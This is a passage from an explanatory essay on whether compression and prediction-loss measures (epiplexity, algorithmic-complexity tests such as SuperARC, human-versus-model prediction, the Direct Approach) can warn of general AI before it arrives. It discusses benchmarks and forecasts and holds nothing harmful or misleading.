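| Varied text | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 million bits |

The model ends with the same loss on the random symbols and the text, so final loss alone would not show that it has learned a great deal from the text and nothing from the random symbols.

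When Finzi and colleagues applied a more rigorous but slower method to real data, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random to the learner, mostly unpredictable details of individual pixels. Even for text, structure made up only a tiny share of the total. These results support the objection's premise that a raw code length is weak evidence about structure, but they don't show that the structure models do learn is shallow.

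Early evidence suggests epiplexity is useful for choosing training data. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. Epiplexity correlated at 0.88 with the models' average score on seven tests, but with only five data points this could easily be misleading. When they used epiplexity to choose the training mixture for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the model averaged 43.3%, compared with 42.2% without selection and 42.8% with the best existing method.

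*PRECOCIAL* (2026) compared 26 programs that generate artificial training data. Models trained on data with more epiplexity tended to predict ordinary text better later (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity), while the final loss on the artificial data was almost uncorrelated with that performance (−0.08). But epiplexity was less reliable for comparing similar programs. In two of three searches for better programs, an earlier version had more epiplexity than the final one but gave worse results.

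Epiplexity would make a poor warning sign, however, mainly because it measures how much a certain kind of learner can learn from a dataset, not how able a model is. Suppose someone invents a better training method, and the losses on the varied text in the table become 5.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.0. The model reaches the same final loss much sooner, which is progress, but the estimate falls from 3.5 million bits to 1 million. Finzi and colleagues tune the training settings to get more accurate estimates, but tuning can't account for methods that haven't been invented yet.

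A breakthrough can also lower epiplexity, so looking only for increases can miss it. In another experiment with cellular automata, models with limited computing power learned a growing collection of approximate rules for how patterns move and collide. Above a certain level of computing power, a model that could work through the intermediate steps did better, probably because it had learned the simple underlying rule and applied it repeatedly. The total code length fell abruptly, and so did epiplexity, because the simple rule takes fewer bits to describe than the collection of approximations.

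Epiplexity also doesn't distinguish useful structure from useless structure. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, and a model could spend a long time learning the structure of Li's highly regular background without getting better at the puzzle. To find out whether what a model has learned carries over to new problems, testers have to give it new problems. Tests such as SuperARC try to do this with data where surface statistics help little.

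## What happens on tests where surface statistics do not help?

A short program can print the digits of π, but the digits look statistically random. As far as anyone can tell, each digit occurs equally often, and so does each short run of digits of the same length. gzip can shrink a text file of them to a little under half its size, but only by storing each digit in less than a full byte, which works because there are just ten different digits. To compress data like this much further, a system has to find the rule that produced it. Several groups have built tests for AI on this idea.

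### Does gzip estimate Kolmogorov complexity?

*A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (Zenil, 2020) argues that gzip and similar compressors estimate entropy, not Kolmogorov complexity. A file that compresses well must contain some regularity, but one that compresses poorly may still come from a short program. Zenil's examples include π and the counting sequence 123456789101112…, and the paper also points to an online encyclopedia of more than 330,000 integer sequences, most of which contain no repeated segments.

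Zenil's alternative starts from the odds of producing a string by accident. Someone who picks digits at random has a chance of 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁰ of producing the first 2,400 digits of π. Someone who types random computer programs has a far better chance. If a 1,000-bit program prints those digits, the chance of typing it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Strings that random programs produce often are therefore strings with short programs. A result called the coding theorem makes this exact, up to a constant:

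K(x) = log₂(1/m(x)) + constant

Here m(x) is the probability that a random program outputs x.

The coding theorem method (CTM) estimates m(x) by running small programs called Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a short table of rules. Zenil and colleagues ran trillions of them on blank tapes and counted how often each string came out. If one in a thousand of the machines that stop outputs a certain string, the string's estimated complexity is about 10 bits, and if one in a million does, it is about 20 bits. Some machines never stop, and no general method can identify them all. For the smallest machines, mathematicians know the most steps a machine can take and still stop, so the researchers can discard any that run longer. For larger machines, they use a time limit.

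The computation this requires limits CTM to strings of about 12 bits. For longer strings, the block decomposition method (BDM) cuts the string into short blocks, looks up each distinct block in the CTM table, and adds log₂ n for a block that occurs n times. If a 48-bit string consists of one 12-bit block repeated four times, and the table gives that block a value of 25 bits, the estimate is 25 + log₂ 4 = 27 bits. If the four blocks were all different and each had a value of 25 bits, the estimate would be 100 bits.

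BDM therefore can't find the program for π either. That program is short because a single rule produces all the digits, but BDM adds up a separate complexity estimate for each block. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) notes that summing local complexities ignores some of the structure that the blocks share. BDM also ignores the order of the blocks. There are only 4,096 different 12-bit blocks, so each occurs about 20 times in a million random bits. Even at 40 bits per distinct block, the estimate comes to about 180,000 bits, less than a fifth of what is needed to describe the string.

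Zenil reports that π scores below the maximum under BDM, and that its score tends to fall with length. But a random string would also score below the maximum, because some blocks repeat by chance before others have appeared.

### Vitányi's criticism

Earlier that year, Paul Vitányi, who helped develop compression distance, had criticised CTM in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), objecting mainly to the constant in the coding theorem. The theorem's proof uses a complicated decoding machine, and the constant includes the length of that machine's description, which Vitányi puts at much more than 100 bits. CTM's estimates are mostly below 20 bits. An estimate of 15 bits that could be off by more than 100 gives almost no information about the true value, so Vitányi calls the method "only suggestive".

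Vitányi also defends ordinary compressors by assuming that natural data contain nothing like the digits of π, and that a good compressor can find most of the regularities they do contain. If so, the compressed size of the data is close to their Kolmogorov complexity.

Zenil replies that this assumption discards the regularities that distinguish Kolmogorov complexity from entropy. Simple rules that produce no repeats are common in science, as in models of population growth. The unknown constant also affects compressors, and they do worst on the short strings that CTM was designed for. Zenil's best argument is that quite different kinds of simple computer rank the most frequent strings similarly. If so, the rankings may be useful even if the numerical estimates are not.

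Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernández-Quiroz (2026) compared the two approaches in *On the Empirical Agreement Between Compression and Program-Execution Approaches to Algorithmic Complexity*. They ranked all binary strings of each length from 12 to 25 bits by BDM and by zlib, which uses the same method as gzip. The correlation between the rankings ranged from 0.25 to 0.44. When they replaced Turing machines with two other simple models of computation, for which they had tables of only shorter strings, the correlation dropped below 0.1.

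Across a million random strings of 500 to 1,500 bits, the two measures had an overall correlation of 0.99, but only because longer strings score higher on both. A control version of BDM that ignored the CTM table did just as well. Among strings of the same length, the correlation was below 0.05. Random strings have almost no structure for the two methods to agree on, so this low correlation is less damaging than it seems.

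Zenil is right that gzip misses an important kind of regularity, and Vitányi is right that CTM's numbers can't be trusted as measurements of Kolmogorov complexity. Neither gzip nor CTM is a reliable standard for judging AI systems. This problem affects SuperARC, a test Zenil co-wrote, which uses CTM and BDM as its standard.

### What SuperARC asks models to do

In *SuperARC* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a test for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and they ran several experiments.

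In one test, three time-series forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. On random sequences, they did about as well as guessing. Other sequences were "climbers", which have unusually low complexity for their length according to CTM and BDM. On these, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

In another test, ChatGPT had to write programs in seven languages to produce given number sequences. Most of the correct programs simply printed the sequence.

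The main test, SuperARC-seq, asked language models for a formula that reproduces each of 100 short binary sequences. The researchers sorted correct answers into three types. Some copied the sequence, some listed the positions of the ones, and the rest used some other formula. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of other formulas, position lists and copies, and each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with how much those answers compress the sequence. A model that copies every sequence can score at most 0.01, and one that lists positions can score at most 0.1.

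| System | Other formula | Listed positions | Copied | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from general intelligence, and that newer versions are often worse than older ones.

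### Reasons to doubt the scores

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use their own method both to define which sequences are simple and to measure how well the answers compress them, and that method gets a perfect score "by design". CTM works from a precomputed table of short strings and the small programs that produce them, so its score of 1.000 on short sequences doesn't show that it could find the rule behind anything outside its table. They also write that the algorithmic approach can accurately predict a sequence of any complexity. No method can do that for random bits, because any predictor gets them right only half the time on average.

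The climber sequences don't clearly separate finding rules from using surface statistics either. The paper's example is 0101010101…, which any program that looks for repeats can continue. Poor results on such a sequence may reflect how forecasting models handle strings of zeros and ones more than their ability to find hidden rules.

The scoring also penalises some answers that are optimal under the theory. If a short sequence has no pattern, the shortest program for it is one that prints it verbatim, yet SuperARC-seq gives that answer at most a hundredth of a point. Compression itself has little effect on the score. The factor δ is the hyperbolic tangent of the ratio of the sequence's estimated complexity to the formula's, so a formula as complex as the sequence achieves no compression but still gets tanh(1), or 0.76 out of a possible 1.

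The strangest result is that 15 of the 28 language models, including the newest, scored zero. They got all 100 sequences wrong, while several older models got them all right by copying. A model that can write software can copy a short string of zeros and ones, so the newer models may have tried to write real formulas and made mistakes, or their answers may have been marked wrong because of their form. Either way, a drop from 0.007 to zero is poor evidence that the models lost reasoning ability.

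The models did much better on integer sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed this to memorised sequences and left those results out of the main ranking. It is reasonable to suspect that the models memorised the Fibonacci numbers, but the researchers could have tested for memorisation with integer sequences from newly invented formulas.

Many of the models are also old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and even the newest, such as ChatGPT-5.2, date from late 2025. The prompts were as simple as possible and included no examples, which makes the comparison cleaner but doesn't show what a model can do when it can run and correct its code.

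### Does further progress require symbolic methods?

The abstract of *SuperARC* (2026) states that further progress in AI "can only be achieved in combination with symbolic approaches", which manipulate explicit rules and programs. Four months after publication, AI systems began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics and computer science.

One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's October 2026 paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input. The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In December, another internal Claude model found a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence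 solved the invariant subspace problem?*

These results refute part of the case in *SuperARC*, which says that today's language models only produce or retrieve models for sequences in their training data and can't put together new solutions. The solution to an open problem isn't in any model's training data. The systems that found these proofs were newer than any on the *SuperARC* list, so the scores may have been fair to the older models, but the paper presents the weakness as a limit on the whole approach.

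The claim about symbolic methods is harder to test because the paper uses the term so broadly, counting agent workflows, document retrieval and even guardrails as attempts at symbolic computation. By that standard, almost any current AI system is partly symbolic, and no result could refute the claim. The mathematical results also have a clearly symbolic element, since a computer proof checker has verified versions of all three.

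OpenAI's October 2026 post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the local smoothing proof, which the company's models found on October 18 and which was not put into the proof-checking language Lean until the next day. The checker therefore confirmed the proof after the models had found it. The systems may have run other programs along the way, so the proofs don't show that neural networks can do without symbolic tools. They do show that progress was possible before CTM, BDM or anything like them became part of the model's core, the "deeper integration" that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend.

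### The KoLMogorov Test

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar task without relying on CTM. A model receives a sequence of bytes and has to write the shortest program that outputs it. The tester runs the program, so one with the wrong output can't pass as correct.

One test sequence is 74 bytes (592 bits) long. It starts with arbitrary numbers, then counts up from 110 in threes, from 156 in ones and from 182 in fives, and ends by repeating some of the early numbers. gzip does not shorten it. A language model with arithmetic coding encodes it in 416 bits, not counting the size of the model. A program that produces the sequence, written in a small language designed for the test, takes 320 bits, of which 181 list the arbitrary numbers.

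The test used recorded speech, human DNA and Wikipedia text, mostly in 128-byte pieces, as well as sequences generated by random programs in the small language. Yoran and colleagues also trained their own models, called SeqCoder, on a million such programs paired with their outputs. The table gives the share of programs that produced the right output and the average length of those programs relative to gzip's output, where a ratio below 1 means the programs were shorter.

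| Model | Text, correct | Text, length ratio | Generated sequences, correct | Generated sequences, length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 6.5% | 3.17 | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 1.94 | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder, 8 billion parameters | 0.0% | – | 92.5% | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's result on text is less impressive than it looks. In a sample of correct programs by GPT-4o and Llama, more than 95% of those for natural data merely repeated the input, compared with 20% of those for generated sequences. Many of the wrong programs contained slips such as repeating a character the wrong number of times. Longer sequences were harder, and Llama's accuracy on one type of audio fell from 47% at 16 bytes to 14% at 128.

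These scores are from March 2025, for models released in 2024. A model can fix counting errors by running its program and comparing the output with the target sequence, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems that work this way. Yoran and colleagues gave small SeqCoder models the result of each line as they wrote it. This helped slightly on audio but lowered accuracy on generated sequences, perhaps because the models had trained only on correct programs and had never learned to fix mistakes.

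SeqCoder's results are a warning that even a test with an endless supply of new problems can reward a narrow skill if all the problems come from the same generator. This fairly small model beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on new sequences from the program generator but almost never succeeded on real data. It had learned to recognise combinations of a few operations, such as counting, repeating and interleaving.

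Natural data avoid this problem, but nobody knows the shortest program for 128 bytes of speech, and much of the recording is probably noise that no program can compress. Yoran and colleagues present not knowing the shortest program as an advantage, because a test with no known best score can't become saturated. For a forecaster, though, a low score could reflect either a weak model or data with little structure left to find.

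### Solving puzzles by compressing them

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) uses compression to solve problems rather than to score models. The problems are from ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles designed to test how well a system learns a new skill from a few examples. Each puzzle has several pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid.

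Suppose we look for the shortest program that prints every grid in the puzzle, and let it print anything in place of the missing answer. A program that uses the hidden rule can be short because it doesn't have to store each output grid separately. The easiest way to fill the gap is to apply the same rule again, which gives the right answer. Searching all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, searches through the settings of a small neural network.

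The network turns a block of input numbers into a probability for each possible colour of each cell, including those in the missing grid. Training reduces the sum of two costs:

- the bits needed to specify the input numbers, which are free if they are random noise and cost more the more precisely they have to be set
- the bits needed to correct the network's predictions for the known grids, which is ordinary prediction loss

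CompressARC leaves the missing grid out of both loss terms and takes the network's prediction for it as the answer. For each puzzle, it trains a new network on that puzzle alone for 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes.

Liao and Gu examined one solution in detail. The puzzle shows a grid divided into boxes, and the solver must colour each box according to its position. After 50 steps, the network had copied the dividing lines. By step 200, it produced blobs of colour bounded by the lines, and by step 350 it was using the right colour for each direction. In the end, 14 of the 18 groups of input numbers carried no information. The other four held the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions. This is good evidence that compression can uncover a rule, because the table is close to how a person would explain the puzzle.

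CompressARC departs somewhat from the pure compression that the theory describes. Its measure of compressed size leaves out the network's 76,000 parameters, which would take up 76 kilobytes at one byte each. Eight 20-by-20 grids take up only about 1.3 kilobytes, so with the parameters included, CompressARC would make a typical puzzle much larger. Liao and Gu also designed the network specifically for these puzzles. It treats rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and it has built-in operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They refined this design using the practice puzzles, so although the network had no earlier training, some knowledge of the puzzles came from its designers.

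### How CompressARC compares with pretrained systems

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and about 35% of the easier practice puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists a score of about 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and gave the work third place in its 2025 paper awards. The table compares CompressARC with other systems. The systems were tested on different sets of puzzles from each benchmark, so small differences in score mean little.

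| System | Learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network (U-Net) | The puzzle itself | 0.75% | – |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% | 4% |
| Brute-force search through hand-written rules | Nothing | 40% | – |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | Internet-scale data | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Internet-scale data | – | 54% |

CompressARC's lead over the U-Net is impressive because both had only the same puzzle to learn from. But the U-Net lacked CompressARC's specialised design, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from compression. The brute-force search did better than CompressARC without learning anything, which suggests that hand-built knowledge of the puzzles helps a great deal.

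Pretrained systems have since moved far ahead. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which limited spending to $0.20 per puzzle, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In late 2025, The Decoder reported that the company Poetiq had passed average human performance by having models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 repeatedly improve their answers. IntuitionLabs, the source of the GPT-5.2 figure, reports that the top score had reached 98% by April 2026, but that leading models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor, at its release.

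CompressARC supports the theoretical claim that compression can produce answers to unfamiliar problems, but its score would have been a poor guide to the field's progress. The systems that came to dominate the benchmark first learned from enormous amounts of data, and their scores don't depend on how short their solutions are.

### Would these tests warn us earlier than text loss?

A high score on a good program-finding test would be stronger evidence of general intelligence than a low loss on text. A model could lower its text loss by another 1% by learning more surnames, but familiar phrases and word frequencies don't help it find the rule behind a new sequence. The tester can also check the model's answer by running the program. If a model began to find short programs for real data that other methods can't compress, it would be doing something close to scientific discovery.

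Low scores are much less informative, and they can do real harm when they lead people to underestimate AI systems. Someone who relied on SuperARC in mid-2026 would have concluded that language models were getting worse at abstraction, a few months before AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Text loss wouldn't have predicted those proofs either, but it wouldn't have suggested that the models were getting worse.

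ARC-AGI-2 was a better indicator in this one case, since scores rose steeply in the year before the proofs. But it is a puzzle benchmark that doesn't reward short programs, so its success here isn't evidence for measuring compression. Scores on its successor are near zero, so the conclusion also depends heavily on which version people look at.

A more useful program-finding test would resemble the one Franz proposed, in which the tester keeps raising the length of the hidden programs. The programs should come from several unrelated generators, some of them secret, so that a specialist like SeqCoder can't do well by learning just one. Models should be able to run code, because that is how people now use them, but with a fixed limit on computation, so that brute-force search isn't mistaken for insight. The tester would know at least one short program for every sequence, and could announce in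 advance what length of hidden program would count as a warning. Until someone has run such a test on several generations of models, a sudden success at finding programs deserves more attention than a small improvement in text loss, but continued failure should not reassure us.

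## Can a prediction score tell us when machines reach human level?

Because prediction loss keeps falling, a warning sign based on it needs a threshold set in advance. Human performance is an obvious choice, and the Hutter Prize's organisers use it for compressing Wikipedia. To use it, we need to know how well people predict text, which is hard to measure.

### Shannon's guessing game

In 1951, Shannon had people guess a passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space until they got each character right. The list of how many guesses each character took is a compressed version of the text, because an identical copy of the guesser would make the same guesses in the same order and could use the list to recover every character.

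Yuxi Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, sets out how Shannon turned these counts into limits on the entropy of English. If p_k is the share of characters that took exactly k guesses, the lower and upper limits in bits per character are

Σ k(p_k − p_{k+1}) log₂ k  and  Σ p_k log₂(1/p_k)

Suppose someone gets 80% of characters on the first guess, 10% on the second, 5% on the third and 5% on the fourth. The lower and upper limits are then 0.5 and 1.02 bits per character. Shannon's results gave 0.6 and 1.3.

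Shannon used people in place of an ideal predictor to estimate the entropy of English. His lower limit isn't a human score, and Liu points out that it can fail if the guesser isn't ideal. For example, a sequence that alternates between two symbols has zero entropy, but someone who deliberately guessed wrong first would always need two guesses, and the formula would give a lower limit of 2 bits.

The upper limit is closer to a measure of human prediction. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people divide their money among bets on all 27 possible next characters, with the correct bet paying 27 to 1. How fast their money grew showed how good their probabilities were and also gave an upper limit of 1.3 bits per character.

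If 1.3 bits is the human level, machines passed it long ago. Chinchilla's result on Wikipedia works out to about 0.66 bits per character, and even the 2024 Hutter Prize record is 0.89. The comparison is rough, because the Wikipedia file contains much predictable formatting and Shannon's passages had no punctuation or capital letters. A fair comparison would require people and models to predict the same text.

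### People against small language models

An estimate that circulated in 2020 put human perplexity at about 12 per word, comfortably better than GPT-3's 20.5. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human sentences sounded, rather than predicting words. The study's researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings of weak language models and extended it far beyond the data.

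In a 2024 journal paper, Shlegeris and colleagues directly compared people with language models in two experiments. In the first, 60 people read random web pages, guessing each token before seeing it. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters, beat every participant.

That experiment tested only the top guess, while prediction loss depends on the whole set of probabilities. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so the second experiment measured ratios between probabilities. Each of 54 participants read a passage and compared two possible next tokens, the real one and one that GPT-2-small had generated. They said how likely each was by choosing one of 11 percentages from 1% to 99%.

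With enough of these ratios, you can calculate a probability. If someone considers one alternative half as likely as the real token, another a quarter as likely, and the rest negligible, they give the real token a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. The researchers couldn't ask about every alternative, so they estimated the sum from a sample. They concluded that people were worse at assigning these probabilities than GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters, though in their abstract they make the more cautious comparison with GPT-2-large.

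Anyone using human-level prediction as the threshold for general intelligence would have concluded that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had reached it, even though the model wrote less coherently than people do, as Shlegeris and colleagues note. They point out that a writer, like a post-trained assistant, needs only one good continuation. Predicting text well requires knowing many facts about names, places and habits of phrasing, which have little to do with whether a text makes sense.

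Passing the human score gave no particular reason to expect the far more capable systems that followed within seven years, so their arrival is weak grounds for calling it an early warning instead of a false alarm. Nobody could tell from the score how much further prediction would have to improve, or whether better prediction would be enough.

### Was the contest unfair to people?

The comparison was unfair to people in several ways. Participants hadn't studied how GPT-2 divides text into tokens, which often splits words in unfamiliar places. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably, although this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. In the second experiment, some participants found the scoring confusing, and people are generally bad at giving precise probabilities. However,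 the sampling method favored people, because it tended to make their loss look lower than it was.

A more serious problem is that the human players had little practice. We call a program superhuman at Go when it beats professionals who have trained since childhood, but the most experienced players of the token game had spent about five hours on it. They were still right only 26% to 32% of the time, and nobody knows how much they would improve with years of training.

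Shlegeris and colleagues think that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but that even the best would probably lose to much larger models. A fairer contest would change the date at which the score wrongly indicates human level, but it wouldn't prevent the error. Even if we generously assume that people can predict as well as GPT-3, machines would have reached human level by this measure in 2020, with a model that usually got five-digit sums wrong.

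### Predicting better than people, and less like them

People read predictable words faster. Psychologists time readers by tracking their eyes or having them press a key to reveal each word, and use language models to estimate how predictable each word is. For years, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2026) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this reversed in studies from about 2022 onward. As models get better at predicting text, they explain reading times better up to a point, then worse.

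They attribute the reversal mainly to memory. A good model gives "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't know where Elvis was born. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, compared with as many as 15 trillion for Llama 3. Models also retain the text in their context almost perfectly. When a passage repeats, they give each repeated word a probability near one, but people don't.

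The evidence for this explanation is still mostly correlational, as Oh and Linzen acknowledge, and becoming less like a human reader doesn't make a model less intelligent. But if they are right, models pass people at prediction largely because they have read and remembered far more. The human score would then be a poor threshold for general intelligence, because general intelligence is partly the ability to learn unfamiliar things, and people learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that models read.

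### How long could a model pass for human?

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a different way to connect loss with human performance. Their method, which the forecasting group Epoch calls the Direct Approach, estimates how much of a model's writing an expert judge would have to read before knowing that a machine wrote it. The method does not consider how well people predict.

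The ideal judge knows how likely each token is from a person and from the model. If a word is three times as likely from the model, the odds shift by a factor of three toward the machine. Some words shift the odds the other way, but on average the logarithm of the odds moves toward the truth by the model's excess loss, meaning its loss minus the entropy of human text. (Strictly, this is the rate when a person wrote the text, but the rate for the model's text is similar if the imitation is close.)

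Suppose the excess loss is 0.01 nats per token and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the judge needs about 4.6 / 0.01 = 460 tokens, roughly a page, to decide. With half the excess loss, the judge needs about 920 tokens.

Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a "slowdown" factor. If a human judge is ten times slower than an ideal judge, the 460 tokens become 4,600. They argue that a model that can pass for a human scientist over a whole paper must be able to do most of what writing such a paper requires.

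To find out how much computing power this would take, they use the scaling law that the developers of Chinchilla published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. The other two terms add up to the excess loss. For the best choice of model size and data, Liu simplifies their sum to 1070/C^0.154 nats per token, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Using a hundred times as many operations therefore halves the excess loss and doubles the length of text over which the model can pass for human.

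This gives an upper bound, because a system can be competent without resembling a person. A Go program can beat every human with moves no human would play. Imitating people closely enough to fool an expert should therefore be at least as hard as matching their ability.

To estimate the bound, Barnett and Besiroglu collected guesses from Epoch's staff. The middle 70% of the range ran from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length of text the model must sustain, and from about 10 to 290 for the slowdown. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53. With these values, the formula gives between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵ operations.

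### What the forecast takes for granted

The method depends on several assumptions:

- A model whose work experts can't tell from a person's is at least as competent as that person.
- The scaling law continues to hold at billions of times the computing power that researchers have tested.
- The statistics of language don't change over time, and one very long sample represents the whole.
- A human judge reasons like the ideal judge, only more slowly.
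- The chosen length of text is long enough to include the hardest reasoning that the work requires.

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere calls the approach elegant but questions most of its assumptions. The scaling law has so many adjustable constants that it can fit past data without predicting the future. Texts that report new discoveries may not follow the statistics of earlier writing. Human judges who knew they were too slow could correct for it, so Sempere suspects that they also make errors, sometimes taking evidence for the machine as evidence for the person.

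Sempere also worries about models that imitate people almost perfectly but occasionally give themselves away, as image generators used to do by drawing mangled hands. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a giveaway that favors a machine author by a million to one, and the rest reveal nothing. The average excess loss is 0.00138 nats per token, so the formula predicts that an ideal judge will reach odds of 100 to 1 after about 3,300 tokens. But the judge learns nothing until the first giveaway, which comes after 10,000 tokens on average.

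The uncertainty in E is probably a bigger problem. Passing for human over a 4,800-token paper, with a slowdown of 10 and a judge who stops at 10-to-1 odds, requires an excess loss of no more than about 0.005 nats per token. An error of 0.01 in the estimate of E would be twice as large as the excess loss we're trying to measure. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the Chinchilla paper, gives E as 1.69 nats per token without error bars. Liu converts this to 0.54 bits per character, while most other estimates of the entropy of English are around 0.8.

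Sempere describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, useful as one input among several. Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimate highly speculative because nobody had tested the method, and they consider the required length of text the largest uncertainty. They suggest trying the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where we know how much computing power it took to match people. Barnett thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI.

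### From 150 words to the year 2133

Liu used the same reasoning to make a much more specific forecast. Liu sets the threshold for general intelligence at an AI scientist whose papers pass peer review, and treats that review as a Turing test. To estimate the slowdown, Liu used a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens. An ideal judge of GPT-4 would have gathered evidence 5 to 14 times as fast, so Liu chose a slowdown of 10. The estimate is crude because the game used several different chatbots and the scaling law describes models before post-training.

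By this calculation, GPT-4 could pass for human for about 150 words. Training a model to do so for a 4,000-word paper, which is 27 times as long, would take about two billion times as much computing power. At GPT-4's assumed training cost of $10 million, that would cost 200 years of the world's economic output. If people devoted half of a growing world economy to the project, they would finish around 2133.

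Liu meant this as an argument against the premise and concluded that the first general intelligence would not be a scaled-up GPT. The date is also based on constant computing prices and no improvement in training methods, which greatly exaggerates the delay.

### The forecasts and what happened

Liu's negative conclusion seems to have held up so far. Developers did not wait for near-perfect imitation, and much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards models for succeeding at tasks. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in late 2026 would be valuable even if every reader could tell a machine had written them.

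The upper bound has been of little practical use. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a hundred-millionth of the 10³⁴ operations at the lower end of the midpoint estimate. These models may still fall short of transformative AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models tried 11 tasks from Epoch's own work in October and couldn't yet automate that work. But the bound is so far above current systems that no one can use it to tell whether transformative AI is one year away or twenty.

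Loss also did not reflect the largest recent change in the pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by a steady 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then began falling seven times as fast. Someone who tracked that loss alone would have missed nearly two years of faster progress in ability.

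### OpenAI's new threshold

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist revived the idea of using prediction loss as a shared measure of general intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss trend for OpenAI's models on a private test set, which Cotra and Denain describe as code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

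Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, without knowing what they will be. The range is based on what earlier models could do at each level of loss, so it doesn't require measuring how well humans predict. The forecast can also be checked. Going from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year, but around three years at the earlier pace. But the forecast extrapolates from one company's models to abilities that nobody has observed, and loss thresholds for single abilities depend on the training data.

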